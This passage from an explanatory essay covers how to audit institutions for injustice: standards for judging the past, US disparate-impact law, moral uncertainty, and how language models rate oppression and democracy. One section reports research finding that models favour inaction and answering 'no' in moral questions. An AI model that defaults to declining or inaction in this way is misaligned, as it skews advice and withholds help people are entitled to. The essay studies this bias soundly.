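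None of these sources works for every audit, but the purpose of an audit narrows the choice. If an official could lose her job over a finding, she should have had fair warning of the standard, which is a reason to prefer the law of the time and the institution's own rules. A legislature deciding whether to change a law can't use that law as its only standard. For most other audits, it is reasonable to use one standard that the institution accepted and another that could show that the first is inadequate. The housing office might then learn that it met the ordinance in the south and that the ordinance allowed it to neglect the north.

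### Judging the past by later standards

A historian or truth commission usually isn't deciding whom to punish, so fair warning matters less. Some philosophers still doubt that people today can sensibly apply their own standards to a distant society. Bernard Williams called his version of this view the relativism of distance. He called a confrontation between two moral outlooks real if people could move from one to the other without losing their grip on reality, and notional if they couldn't. Nobody today could take up the life of a medieval samurai, so the confrontation with his outlook is only notional, and Williams thought there was little point in asking whether that outlook was right or wrong.

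Williams's relativism of distance is of limited use to auditors. He thought that justice might be an exception, and audits of the past are usually about injustice. He also meant distance between moral outlooks, not a number of years. Opponents of racial covenants were fighting them in court in the 1920s, so people who recorded covenants in 1930 lived among others who already condemned the practice.

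The philosopher Miranda Fricker replied to Williams in a 2010 paper that distance matters for blame rather than for moral judgment in general. On her view, we can call a past practice wrong, but we shouldn't blame people whose society gave them no way to recognize that it was wrong. If someone could have recognized it only through an exceptional leap beyond the moral thinking of the day, she suggests disappointment in them as a milder response than blame. So a model that calls the covenants unjust still needs a separate reason to blame the clerk who recorded them.

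The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams is more suspicious of moral ignorance. She argues that people often choose not to know what they could easily find out, particularly when they benefit from a practice. A model can search letters, newspapers and court files for objections made at the time. A protest addressed to the county recorder in 1928 would be good evidence that the clerk could have thought of the same objection. Finding no protest would be weaker evidence of the opposite, because archives tend to keep officials' letters rather than those of the people the officials excluded.

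### Whether old wrongs lapse

Even if a past act was plainly unjust, it may be unclear what anyone owes for it now. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in a 1992 article, *Superseding Historic Injustice*, that a change in circumstances can make it just to keep what someone once took unjustly. In his example, several groups on a savanna each have their own waterhole. One group starts using another's without permission, which is unjust because the first group has enough water of its own. A drought then dries up every waterhole except the one these two groups share. It is now just for the newcomers to keep using it, because they would die without the water and the owners can no longer rightly exclude them.

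Waldron, a New Zealander, had in mind the land claims of indigenous peoples such as the Māori. He argues that supersession can happen, but he doesn't claim that it has happened in every such case. Showing that it has requires showing that circumstances changed in a way that matters to justice. He also accepts that a state may have good reason to acknowledge an old wrong with a symbolic payment, as the United States did for the Japanese Americans it had interned.

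The drought gives the newcomers a right to share the water, not to own the waterhole. The political theorist Jeff Spinner-Halev also objects that some injustices began long ago and never stopped, so it is too early to say that claims arising from them have lapsed. Timothy Waligore, another theorist, argues that a history of injustice can change what counts as fair treatment today, because people whom a state has wronged may need stronger assurance that it now respects them. Waldron's argument could also give a government an incentive to settle its own citizens on seized land, wait, and then point to their needs. His argument does suggest a reply, that the settlers' grandchildren need somewhere to live and took nothing from anyone, but this is uncomfortable for the family still waiting to return.

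An auditor can report the original injustice without resolving any of this. Supersession matters once the audit turns to redress, and the auditor should then treat similar claims alike. Communist governments in Eastern Europe seized family farms in the 1940s and 1950s, and the heirs' claims resemble those of indigenous groups in some respects but not others. A model that finds one set of claims still valid and the other superseded needs to identify a difference in circumstances that explains the different findings.

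### One hiring test

Suppose an employer gives a test to 100 applicants from one ethnic group and 100 from another. Sixty applicants in the first group pass, compared with 40 in the second. Everyone answers the same questions and needs the same mark, the graders don't see names, and nothing suggests that the employer chose the test to keep either group out.

The employer did nothing wrong by the standard of equal treatment. Under that standard, the gap matters only as possible evidence of a hidden intent to discriminate, and there is no other sign of one.

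The four-fifths guideline looks at results. It belongs to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. It compares a group's pass rate with that of the most successful group:

0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67

A ratio of pass rates below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the test disproportionately excludes a group. If 60 of 100 applicants in one group pass and 40 of 100 in another, the ratio is 0.67, and the second group would have needed 48 passes to reach 0.80. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1 time in 100. The guideline allows for small samples, since 6 passes out of 10 against 4 out of 10 gives the same ratio but could easily be luck. The result also depends on counting passes rather than failures. If 95% of one group and 90% of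 another passed, the ratio would be about 0.95, well above the threshold, although the second group failed twice as often.

A low ratio doesn't show that the test is unfair, because the employer may be able to justify the gap under the job-relatedness standard. That standard goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court held them unlawful even though the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, frames the question in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* as whether a screening device measures what the job requires. She worries about AI systems that reject qualified people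 for reasons that even the employer can't adequately explain. A search for discriminatory intent could easily miss such a case.

She can't answer her question from pass rates. Suppose the employer once hired 200 people regardless of their scores, and 75% of those who had passed did the job well, compared with 72% of those who had failed. The test then barely predicts job performance, and people are losing jobs over it. If the figures were 85% and 50%, the test would be clearly job-related. The employer could still be in the wrong if it refused an equally effective test with a smaller gap in pass rates between groups. Whether it did so is the last of the three steps in a lawsuit under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination.

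Title VII doesn't say how job-related a test has to be. In June 2026 the Justice Department's legal advisers gave employers a much easier standard. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), courts should presume that tests are job-related, and an employer need only show that a test is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. With the 75% and 72% figures, the test has four possible verdicts:

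| Standard | Verdict on the test |
|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Fair |
| Four-fifths guideline | Adverse impact, so the employer must justify the test |
| Job-relatedness, requiring evidence that scores predict performance | Unfair |
| Job-relatedness, requiring only a rational purpose | Probably fair |

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others and the city feared a lawsuit over the gap. The Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful discrimination, since the city had no strong basis for expecting to lose such a lawsuit. That danger is real, but a useless test also harms the qualified applicants it turns away. The two verdicts on job-relatedness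 differ mainly over which of these mistakes is worse.

### The current law on unequal results

A model that learned US employment law from older documents may be wrong about the current law. Liability for unequal results, which lawyers call disparate impact, is still part of Title VII because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. In 2025 President Trump directed federal agencies, through Executive Order 14281, to make enforcing it a low priority. The order can't amend the statute, and Taft's *Executive Order 14281*, a law firm's guide, advises employers that workers can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII and state laws. UNC School of Government's *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration* (2025) concludes that court precedent treats disparate impact as lawful and constitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't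 bind the courts.

The four-fifths guideline is in a weaker position. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the federal personnel office removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its rules on July 31, 2026, though agencies must still use job-related selection procedures. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. In its regulatory agenda, the government projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but National Law Review noted that the EEOC had not issued a final rule.

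The answer also depends on the kind of institution being audited. A different statute, Title VI, covers programmes that receive federal money. The law firm Ogletree lists several departments that have removed disparate impact from their Title VI rules. Anyone who asks a model to apply "discrimination law" should therefore name the statute and date, and supply the current text.

### Reporting every verdict or weighting them

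If the auditor of the hiring test publishes only the table of verdicts, the employer still has to decide whether to use the test next year. Each verdict depends on one standard, so a reader who rejects that standard can still use the other verdicts. But the choice of standards can mislead readers. If the auditor added three more versions of equal treatment, a journalist could report that most standards clear the employer. That count would give each standard equal weight, which nobody has argued for.

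Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have a method for reaching one decision. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord set it out in their 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty*. A person assigns each moral theory a credence, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how confident she is in it. She then asks how good or bad each theory considers each option, multiplies by the credences, and adds up the results. In terms of wrongs to avoid,

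expected wrong of an option = sum over theories of (credence in the theory × size of the wrong according to it)

Suppose the employer must keep or discard the test results. Under the equal-treatment standard, discarding them would wrong the people who passed, which the auditor counts as a wrong of size 10, and keeping them would not be wrong. Under the stricter job-relatedness standard, keeping them would wrong the people whom a useless test excluded, which she counts as a wrong of size 20, and discarding them would not be wrong.

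| Credence in equal treatment | Credence in job-relatedness | Expected wrong of keeping | Expected wrong of discarding | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | Keep |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | Discard |

Lowering the credence from 0.7 to 0.6 reverses the verdict, and few people could say which number better describes their confidence in a moral theory. At 0.6, under this method, the auditor should discard the results even though she thinks equal treatment is more likely to be the right standard, because keeping them would be the worse mistake if she is wrong. Changing the figure of 20 to 10 would lower the expected wrong of keeping the results to 4 and reverse the verdict again.

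Neither standard implies that one wrong is twice as large as the other. Defenders of credence-weighting know that theories lack a common unit, and they have proposed ways to rescale them or treat them as weighted votes. The auditor would then have to choose among those proposals, and philosophers disagree about them too.

Weighting can even give opposite answers depending on where the auditor applies it. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, describes a version of this problem for a judge who is torn between three legal theories. In the hiring case, suppose that a test is unfair only if the gap is large enough to matter and the employer lacks a good reason for the test. The auditor gives three views equal credence:

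| View | Is the gap large enough? | Does the employer lack a good reason? | Is the test unfair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |

For each separate question, the answer is yes under two of the three views. If every answer is yes, the test is unfair. But under two of the three views, the test is fair overall. An auditor who reports only a weighted total would hide this conflict from her readers.

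Cox, a law professor at Fordham University, mainly asks what judges should do when they don't know which theory of judging is right. In her invented case, *Primo v. Turner*, a driverless car is speeding towards a crowded intersection. Turner hacks it and forces it to swerve into Primo, a cyclist, who sues her. Under one theory, Primo should win because Turner used him as a mere means to save others; under the other, Turner should win because public necessity is a complete defence. The judge thinks each theory has a 50% chance of being right, and a wrong ruling would be equally serious under both. Cox argues that he may as well toss a coin but shouldn't admit it in his opinion. Under both theories, the case has a clear answer and a ruling based on a coin toss is wrong. Even a conscientious judge may therefore publish reasons that aren't the ones he acted on.

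Cox's argument weakens the claim that human judges are preferable because they can explain their decisions. She also rejects programming a machine with the most plausible theory and ignoring the rest. Suppose the auditor is most confident in equal treatment, and the employer is choosing between two new tests that would treat everyone alike. Equal treatment gives no reason to prefer either. If one of them predicts job performance much better, choosing it is no worse by the auditor's preferred standard and avoids a possible wrong by another. A machine that followed only the preferred standard could choose the worse test. It would also ignore how serious a mistake would be if that standard were wrong.

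An auditor is in an easier position than Cox's judge. The judge has to declare a winner, and if he admits his uncertainty, his ruling becomes one that is wrong under both theories. An auditor can write that the test is fair by the standard of equal treatment but unfair by the stricter standard of job-relatedness, and supporters of both standards can accept that. Some will still consider it evasive, particularly if they think the answer is obvious, but the auditor isn't claiming that the case is a toss-up or that the standards are equally good.

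If the employer wants a single recommendation, the auditor can ask for the employer's credences and explain at what point the recommendation changes. With wrongs of 10 and 20, the employer should keep the results only if its credence in equal treatment is above two-thirds. It can then argue about its credence, and about the values of 10 and 20, with the applicants who failed.

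## Rating injustice and democracy on a scale

Researchers who want to compare many institutions or countries often ask for a number instead of a written verdict. Somebody then has to write a rubric, a set of rules that a person or a model follows to choose a rating. The rubric's writer has to choose between standards, as the auditor of the hiring test did, but someone who later sees a 4 in a spreadsheet may never learn which standard the writer chose.

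### Ethnic groups rated from 1 to 5

HSO-Bench tests whether language models can rate how badly a country has treated an ethnic group over its history, so a high rating is also an accusation against the country's institutions. *Assessing Historical Structural Oppression Worldwide via Rule-Guided Prompting of Large Language Models* (Tran, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) introduces the test, which uses 334 answers from a multilingual survey about COVID-19 in which people described their ethnic background in their own words. The answers come from 10 countries (counting Palestine and Puerto Rico), with 11 to 50 from each.

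The scale runs from 1, "little to no oppression", to 5, "severe oppression". Oppression is a thick concept, so each level combines facts about exclusion with a judgment of how bad it was. The description of level 5 also combines a relative standard, that the group is the most oppressed in its society, with an absolute one, that it has suffered severe oppression. In a fairly equal country, the worst-treated group would meet the first standard but not the second.

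The prompt told the model that it was a cultural sociologist, gave it one person's country and self-description, and asked for a rating and an explanation based on the five definitions. The model received no historical records, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training. Early prompts produced answers that the researchers considered inaccurate, and they added six rules:

| Rule, shortened | Consequence |
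|---|---|
| 1. Consider only historical and systemic oppression, not economic success or achievements. | A group that prospered despite persecution gets no lower rating. |
| 2. Judge the group's history in this country, not its position worldwide. | Persecution that drove a family to emigrate doesn't count. |
| 3. Treat a national label such as "Brazilian" as the dominant ethnic group. | A minority citizen who gives only a nationality gets the majority's rating. |
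| 4. For mixed privileged and oppressed ancestry, lean towards the oppressed side. | One marginalised ancestor can raise the rating. |
| 5. Without evidence of structural disadvantage, give a low score. | Groups with few surviving records tend to score low. |
| 6. Give a 4 or 5 only for long-term exclusion across several areas of life. | A brief but brutal persecution may score no higher than 3. |

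Tran and colleagues then compared the ratings from three models with reference ratings by people:

| Model | Prompt | Correlation | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Scale only | 0.831 | 51.5% | 0.374 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Scale and rules | 0.852 | 60.8% | 0.482 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Scale only | 0.733 | 41.9% | 0.239 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Scale and rules | 0.755 | 54.2% | 0.408 |
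| GPT-4o mini | Scale only | 0.801 | 58.1% | 0.448 |
| GPT-4o mini | Scale and rules | 0.820 | 57.5% | 0.440 |

The figures 0.852 and 60.8% describe the same 334 ratings, but 0.852 sounds much better, and an abstract usually has room for only one figure. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are little evidence of how well current models would do.

### Correlation, exact agreement and kappa

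Correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Exact agreement is the share of cases in which the two ratings are identical. Suppose people rate four groups 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, although none of the ratings match.

Some exact agreement happens by luck, particularly if both raters use one level most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

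kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what the raters would reach if each used every level as often as before but assigned the ratings at random. For Gemini with the rules, the published figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.243:

kappa = (0.608 − 0.243) / (1 − 0.243) = 0.482

Gemini therefore got a little less than half of the way from luck to perfect agreement. No single statistic is enough, as three invented models show when people have rated four groups 1, 2, 3 and 4:

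| Model's ratings | Correlation | Exact agreement | Kappa | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 0% | −0.23 | +1.00 |
| 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.89 | 50% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 1 | 0.13 | 75% | 0.67 | −0.75 |

The model that rates the groups 1, 2, 3 and 1 has the best exact agreement but the worst correlation, because its only mistake is very large. The model that rates them 2, 2, 3 and 3 has an average difference of zero, but it underrates the worst case and overrates the mildest.

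Real models also compress the scale in this way. In *Populism Meets AI*, Jung, Chatterlev and colleagues (2025) had several models, including GPT-5, grade 12 political speeches for populism from 0 to 2. They gave the models the rubric that human coders learn from, along with ten example speeches and their scores. Most of the models still graded the least populist speeches too high and the most populist too low, while broadly keeping them in the right order. These errors matter little to a researcher who only wants to know which kinds of speech are more populist. But if a rule attached a consequence to every score above 1.5, some of the most populist speakers would escape it because the model scored their speeches too low.

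On HSO-Bench, Gemini with the rules missed the reference rating in 131 of 334 cases. Its average error was only 0.401 levels per case, so at most three of those misses were by two or more levels. The kappa understates this agreement because this version of it counts a miss by one level as heavily as a miss by four. Correlation is also flawed here because it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although Tran and colleagues say they don't assume equal steps.

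### Errors and disputed answers

The larger errors came mostly from GPT-3.5 Turbo, from a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and from Algeria. Models repeatedly gave a 4 to Algerians who called themselves "algérien" or "Arabo-musulman", citing colonial rule and exclusion. These people belong to the national majority, and the reference rating was 1.

The models may have been right. France ruled Algeria until 1962 and for most of that time denied full citizenship to nearly all Muslims there, and the rubric's description of level 4 lists colonization as a form of exclusion. Someone who gives the majority a 1 is judging mainly by who has held power since independence. The rubric doesn't define how far back "historical" goes, so the rating depends on how far back the rater chooses to look.

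Other errors came from guessing who a word referred to. For an American who wrote "Indian", the human raters assumed Indian origin and gave a 2, while Gemini in one run assumed a Native American and gave a 5. Either reading is possible, and a careful auditor would have asked the respondent. For "White" in Palestine, the human raters gave a 1, but models consistently gave a 4, apparently because they applied the situation of Palestinians in general.

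Tran and colleagues call the reference ratings expert annotations. The annotators were student researchers trained in sociological methods, who consulted academic and historical sources, wrote down their reasons and settled each rating by consensus. The procedure was careful, but some of the ratings are odd. In Algeria, the reference rating was 1 for "magrebin" and 4 for "Nord-africaine", though the two words mean nearly the same thing. It was 1 for "Arabo-musulman" and 4 for "Musulemane", in a country where almost everyone is Muslim. The students may have had a reason, such as a guess that some of these people were Berbers. Still, a model that gave "magrebin" and "Nord-africaine" the same rating would have lost a point on one of them.

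The researchers did not measure how often two students working separately would have agreed, so nobody can say whether 60.8% is poor or close to the best possible.

### Moral choices inside the rules

Rule 2 mostly helps a model interpret the question, since "Hispanic" means something different in Brazil and in the United States. Rule 4 reflects a moral and political position. Tran and colleagues justify it on the grounds that many societies have treated people of mixed ancestry as outsiders, and they cite the American "one-drop rule", under which any African ancestry made a person legally Black. Where a society did that, leaning towards the marginalised side accurately reflects how it treated people. But Rule 4 applies everywhere, and they note that in Brazil classification can depend on skin colour instead. A Brazilian who looks white, lives as white and mentions an Indigenous great-grandmother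 could get a higher rating than the way he is treated would justify.

Other rules would bother people with different politics. A conservative might object to rule 1, because a group's present success is some evidence that the barriers have fallen. A progressive might object to rule 5, because governments that persecuted people often kept no record of it. Rule 6 requires exclusion to be long-term, which puts duration ahead of cruelty, and many people would put cruelty first.

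Some such rules are unavoidable, and written rules are better than unwritten ones because a critic can change them and run the model again. Tran and colleagues could, for example, reverse rule 4 and see whether a finding about health still held. The rules raised agreement for Gemini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, since the rules specified how to resolve the kinds of case on which the models had differed from the researchers. For GPT-4o mini, the rules raised the correlation but slightly lowered exact agreement.

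### How V-Dem measures democracy

Political scientists have much more experience rating democracy. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, relies on over 4,200 scholars and other experts. According to V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the project measures more than 600 attributes of democracy in 202 countries and territories. Several experts usually answer each question about a country, and a statistical model adjusts for differences in how strictly they rate.

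V-Dem's questions contain value judgments too. One rates academic freedom from 0 ("not respected by public authorities") to 4 ("fully respected"). Because the answers refer mainly to public authorities, a ministry that bans a book lowers the score, while students or donors who get a lecturer fired from a private college may not affect it. People who worry most about governments will like this rubric better than people who worry most about campus pressure.

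V-Dem's founders are open about such choices. In *Methodology*, Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026) write that there is no consensus on what democracy means beyond a vague notion of rule by the people, and they publish separate indices for five conceptions of it. Their electoral index has five components, each scored from 0 to 1: elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association, suffrage and freedom of expression. The index is the average of two numbers. One is the product of all five components, so a very low score on any of them makes it low. The other is a weighted average, so a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. Elected officials and suffrage are weighted 1/8 each, and the other three 1/4 each.

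Suppose a country is perfect in every respect except that it doesn't let women vote, so that suffrage is 0.5. Then

product = 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.50

weighted average = 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/4 + (0.5 × 1/8) + 1/4 = 0.94

index = (0.50 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.72

Coppedge and colleagues argue for letting other freedoms compensate. Switzerland denied women the vote in national elections until 1971, but Swiss women could strike, join associations and read a free press, unlike people in Mussolini's Italy. Someone who thinks that a state without votes for women isn't a democracy at all would prefer to multiply the component scores. Coppedge and colleagues report that the alternative formulas they tried correlate with the official one at 0.94 to 0.99 and differ mainly in their average values. The choice of formula therefore has little effect on how countries rank, but it has a large effect on whether a given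 country counts as a democracy.

### Models that lean in one direction

Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, tested whether models could do the experts' work. They chose 53 V-Dem indicators that require judgment, such as whether the media are biased against the opposition, and left out factual ones, such as the year of universal suffrage. They asked two models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 70B, all 53 questions about each of 171 countries for the year 2023. Of the 9,063 questions put to each model, Llama failed to answer 129 and GPT-4o refused five. The prompts used the wording of V-Dem's codebook but included no documents or examples. V-Dem released its 2023 ratings after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised them. The exercise cost less than €150, and the researchers estimate that human coders would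 have cost tens of thousands.

The models usually rated a country's stronger institutions above its weaker ones, as the experts did. But GPT-4o's ratings were 0.28 points lower than the experts' on average, and lower in about 80% of countries. Llama's were 0.5 points higher on average, and higher in 97% of countries. Half a point is a large difference, since most of the indicators have four or five levels. The models' ratings were close to the experts' on countries where the experts agreed with each other. They differed most on countries where the experts disagreed, which is where a second opinion would have been most useful.

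Weidmann and colleagues call these gaps differences rather than errors because nobody knows the true value. When they averaged the two models' ratings, the difference shrank to about 0.1, because one model happened to give more negative ratings than humans did and the other more positive ones. If both models had given more negative ratings, their average would also have been more negative, and nobody could have detected this without human ratings to compare it with.

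In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) gave the same questions to three newer models: GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model; Qwen3.8-27B, an open model; and JEV, a commercial model that gives a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They also recalculated the older models' figures. The last column covers the 877 ratings that the experts had changed since 2022.

| Model | Average difference from experts | Correlation | Exact agreement | Exact agreement on changed ratings |
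|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | +0.50 | 0.50 | 46% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | −0.28 | 0.63 | 49% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.17 | 0.59 | 51% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.09 | 0.63 | 52% | 38% |
| JEV | −0.16 | 0.68 | 54% | 36% |

The lean has shrunk, but exact agreement has barely improved. All three newer models rate countries lower than the experts do, so averaging their ratings would still leave them about 0.14 below the experts'. These are not the strongest models available, and Denney and DiGiuseppe ran GPT-6 Luna and Qwen with reasoning switched off, so a stronger model with reasoning switched on might do better.

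The newer models had one advantage in the comparison, because V-Dem's 2023 ratings were public before developers trained them, but they can't have memorised many of the ratings. The experts changed fewer than 10% of their ratings between 2022 and 2023, so anyone who copied the previous year's ratings would have matched about 90%. The models did worst on the ratings that had changed, which matter most for detecting democratic decline.

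### Whether the experts are too pessimistic

Calling GPT-4o too gloomy assumes that the experts are about right. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that experts who are pessimistic about democracy worldwide give lower ratings to the countries they assess. The global decline in V-Dem's data would then come partly from the experts' pessimism. If the experts' ratings were 0.2 points too low, GPT-4o's would be 0.48 too low and Llama's only 0.3 too high.

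Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested this claim on 334 of V-Dem's experts, about a fifth of those who rated countries in 2024. They registered their main analyses in advance. Of the experts, 88% thought that democracy around the world had declined over the past decade. The researchers asked a random half of them about global democracy first and then about their own country, and asked the other half in the opposite order. If pessimism about the world affects how experts judge their own country, those asked about the world first should judge their own country more harshly.

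On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), experts who first answered the question about global democracy rated the trend in their own country's democracy at 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from −0.11 to 0.02, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The same experts also rated the trend in their country's restaurant quality lower, at 0.63 compared with 0.71, and this difference was statistically significant. Marquardt and colleagues infer that a gloomy question can affect experts' opinions of local matters, but not of democracy, which is their speciality.

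That inference is a little too strong. The two confidence intervals overlap, and the democracy interval includes a drop larger than the restaurant effect. The experts had also been reading about democratic decline for years, so one extra question may not have made them much more pessimistic.

The researchers compared the experts' opinions with their earlier V-Dem ratings. Experts' views of their own country's trend predicted those ratings better than their views of the world did. In a simulation of the liberal democracy indicators, a group as pessimistic as the real experts gave a median change of −0.03 between 2012 and 2023, on a scale from −1 to 1. An equally optimistic group gave +0.04. Marquardt and colleagues consider this gap small, and it is far too small to explain a steep fall in any one country. But the average change in the experts' actual ratings was also only −0.03, so if the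 whole gap came from bias, neutral experts would have reported almost no average decline. Bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because people who watch their own country decline may become gloomier about the world. The test makes a large bias in individual countries unlikely, but it doesn't settle how much bias affects the global average.

This argument also applies to AI models. They learned about these countries from texts by journalists and academics, many of whom share the experts' mood, which may be one reason the newer models all tend to give low ratings.

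### What agreement with a rubric can show

If a model matches trained raters on a good sample of cases, a researcher can use it for similar cases and save a great deal of money. Agreement also suggests that the rubric is clear enough for different readers to apply the same way. How much agreement to expect depends on how often the raters agree with each other. In another of Denney and DiGiuseppe's tests, people judged which of two survey answers showed more knowledge of economics. Two judgments of the same pair matched only 75% of the time, and no model could have agreed with more than 87% of the judgments, so a score of 80% is impressive on that task, though it would be poor on one where people almost never differ.

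High agreement doesn't show that the rubric uses the right standard, because a model could follow the opposite of rule 4 just as perfectly as it follows rule 4.

It also doesn't show that the model weighed any evidence. To test Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that liberty depends on a balance between the power of the state and that of society, Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two other models score both powers from 0 to 10 in twelve countries, mostly decade by decade. For each period, a model first listed the main events and then gave its scores. Claude's list for Britain in 1829–1838 ends with a remark that the two economists use this era as an example of balanced growth, so the model had already written down their verdict when it chose the scores.

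Songhori therefore treats agreement with V-Dem, and between models, as consistency with received opinion rather than accuracy. He also checks whether the scores change at the same times, because two series that both rise over two centuries will correlate even if they rise at different times. For British society, the correlation between Claude's scores and V-Dem's falls from 0.70 to 0.21 when he compares changes instead of levels.

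Disagreement between a model and a researcher is just as hard to interpret. Songhori expected the models to describe Zambia as a state that exists mainly on paper, but they scored it as a fairly balanced democracy. After looking at the country's peaceful transfers of power since 1991, he concluded that the score was defensible. Tran and colleagues, by contrast, counted a model's rating of 4 for an Algerian as an error. In both cases, only an argument about the country's history could settle whether the model or the researcher was right.

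### Letting models find the facts

V-Dem's experts don't record the facts behind their ratings, which makes that kind of argument difficult. In *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Maerz and Weidmann propose that models supply those facts. For each country, year and indicator, a model with web access would collect background information with references. The experts would check it and make the judgment themselves. A pilot study on version 16 of the V-Dem data covers influential indicators that depend on events, in preparation for an experiment during the coding of version 17.

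This division of labour lets an expert check whether police really arrested an editor in March, and lets a critic who thinks a rating is too harsh see which events the expert had in mind. The model can still influence the rating, because an expert who reads ten accurate items about arrests may not notice that the model left out a court ruling that freed the editors. One question about world democracy apparently changed experts' opinions of restaurants, so a page of selected events could well affect a rating of press freedom. The pilot also has the model produce provisional ratings to compare with V-Dem's human ones. In the experiment, it would be safer to withhold the model's ratings until the experts have given their own, and to have some experts work without the model's material so that the researchers can measure how much it changes the scores.

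## Getting a stable moral judgment out of a model

Asking a model once whether an institution acted unjustly shows only one of the answers it could have given. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports how GPT-4o answered when asked 1,000 times about the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and against it 30.7% of the time. Most of its other answers avoided a clear yes or no. Another OpenAI model, o1-mini, advised pulling the lever 99.2% of the time.

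A single answer doesn't show whether the model would repeat it 99% of the time or 41%. Asking the same question many times does, but it can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. To find those mistakes, auditors have to change the question in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict and see whether they do.

### Yes-or-no questions and doing nothing

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with a representative sample of 285 Americans. Thirteen of the questions were moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). Nine others set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

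In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more often than people did, a tendency called omission bias. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it didn't, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

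Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no". The researchers tested this on conflicts adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They worded the question in two ways, one about doing something and the other about not doing it. People's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings, and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. A model with this bias could answer "no" both when an auditor asks whether the housing office acted fairly and when she asks whether it acted unfairly.

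Newer models have the same problem in more varied forms. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models and collected 1.35 million answers. Huang varied the question and the order and labels of the options to separate a preference for the word "no" from a preference for the option printed last. On a scale where −1 means always answering "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off scored −0.91. The preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and the preference for the last option accounted for −0.21.

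GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, seemed almost unbiased when it answered yes or no. But when Huang labelled the answers A and B, it leaned strongly (+0.42) towards whichever answer agreed with the question. An auditor who only reversed a yes-or-no question would have missed this. Reasoning reduced some of the effects, and Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting had only small ones. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) also found that models' answers could depend on whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)".

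Huang's remedy is to have models state their decisions in their own words instead of choosing from listed answers. A second model then recorded which side each decision took. The answering models took a clear side in 97.5% of about 23,000 answers. Two recording models from different families agreed on 99.3% of the answers and never recorded opposite sides.

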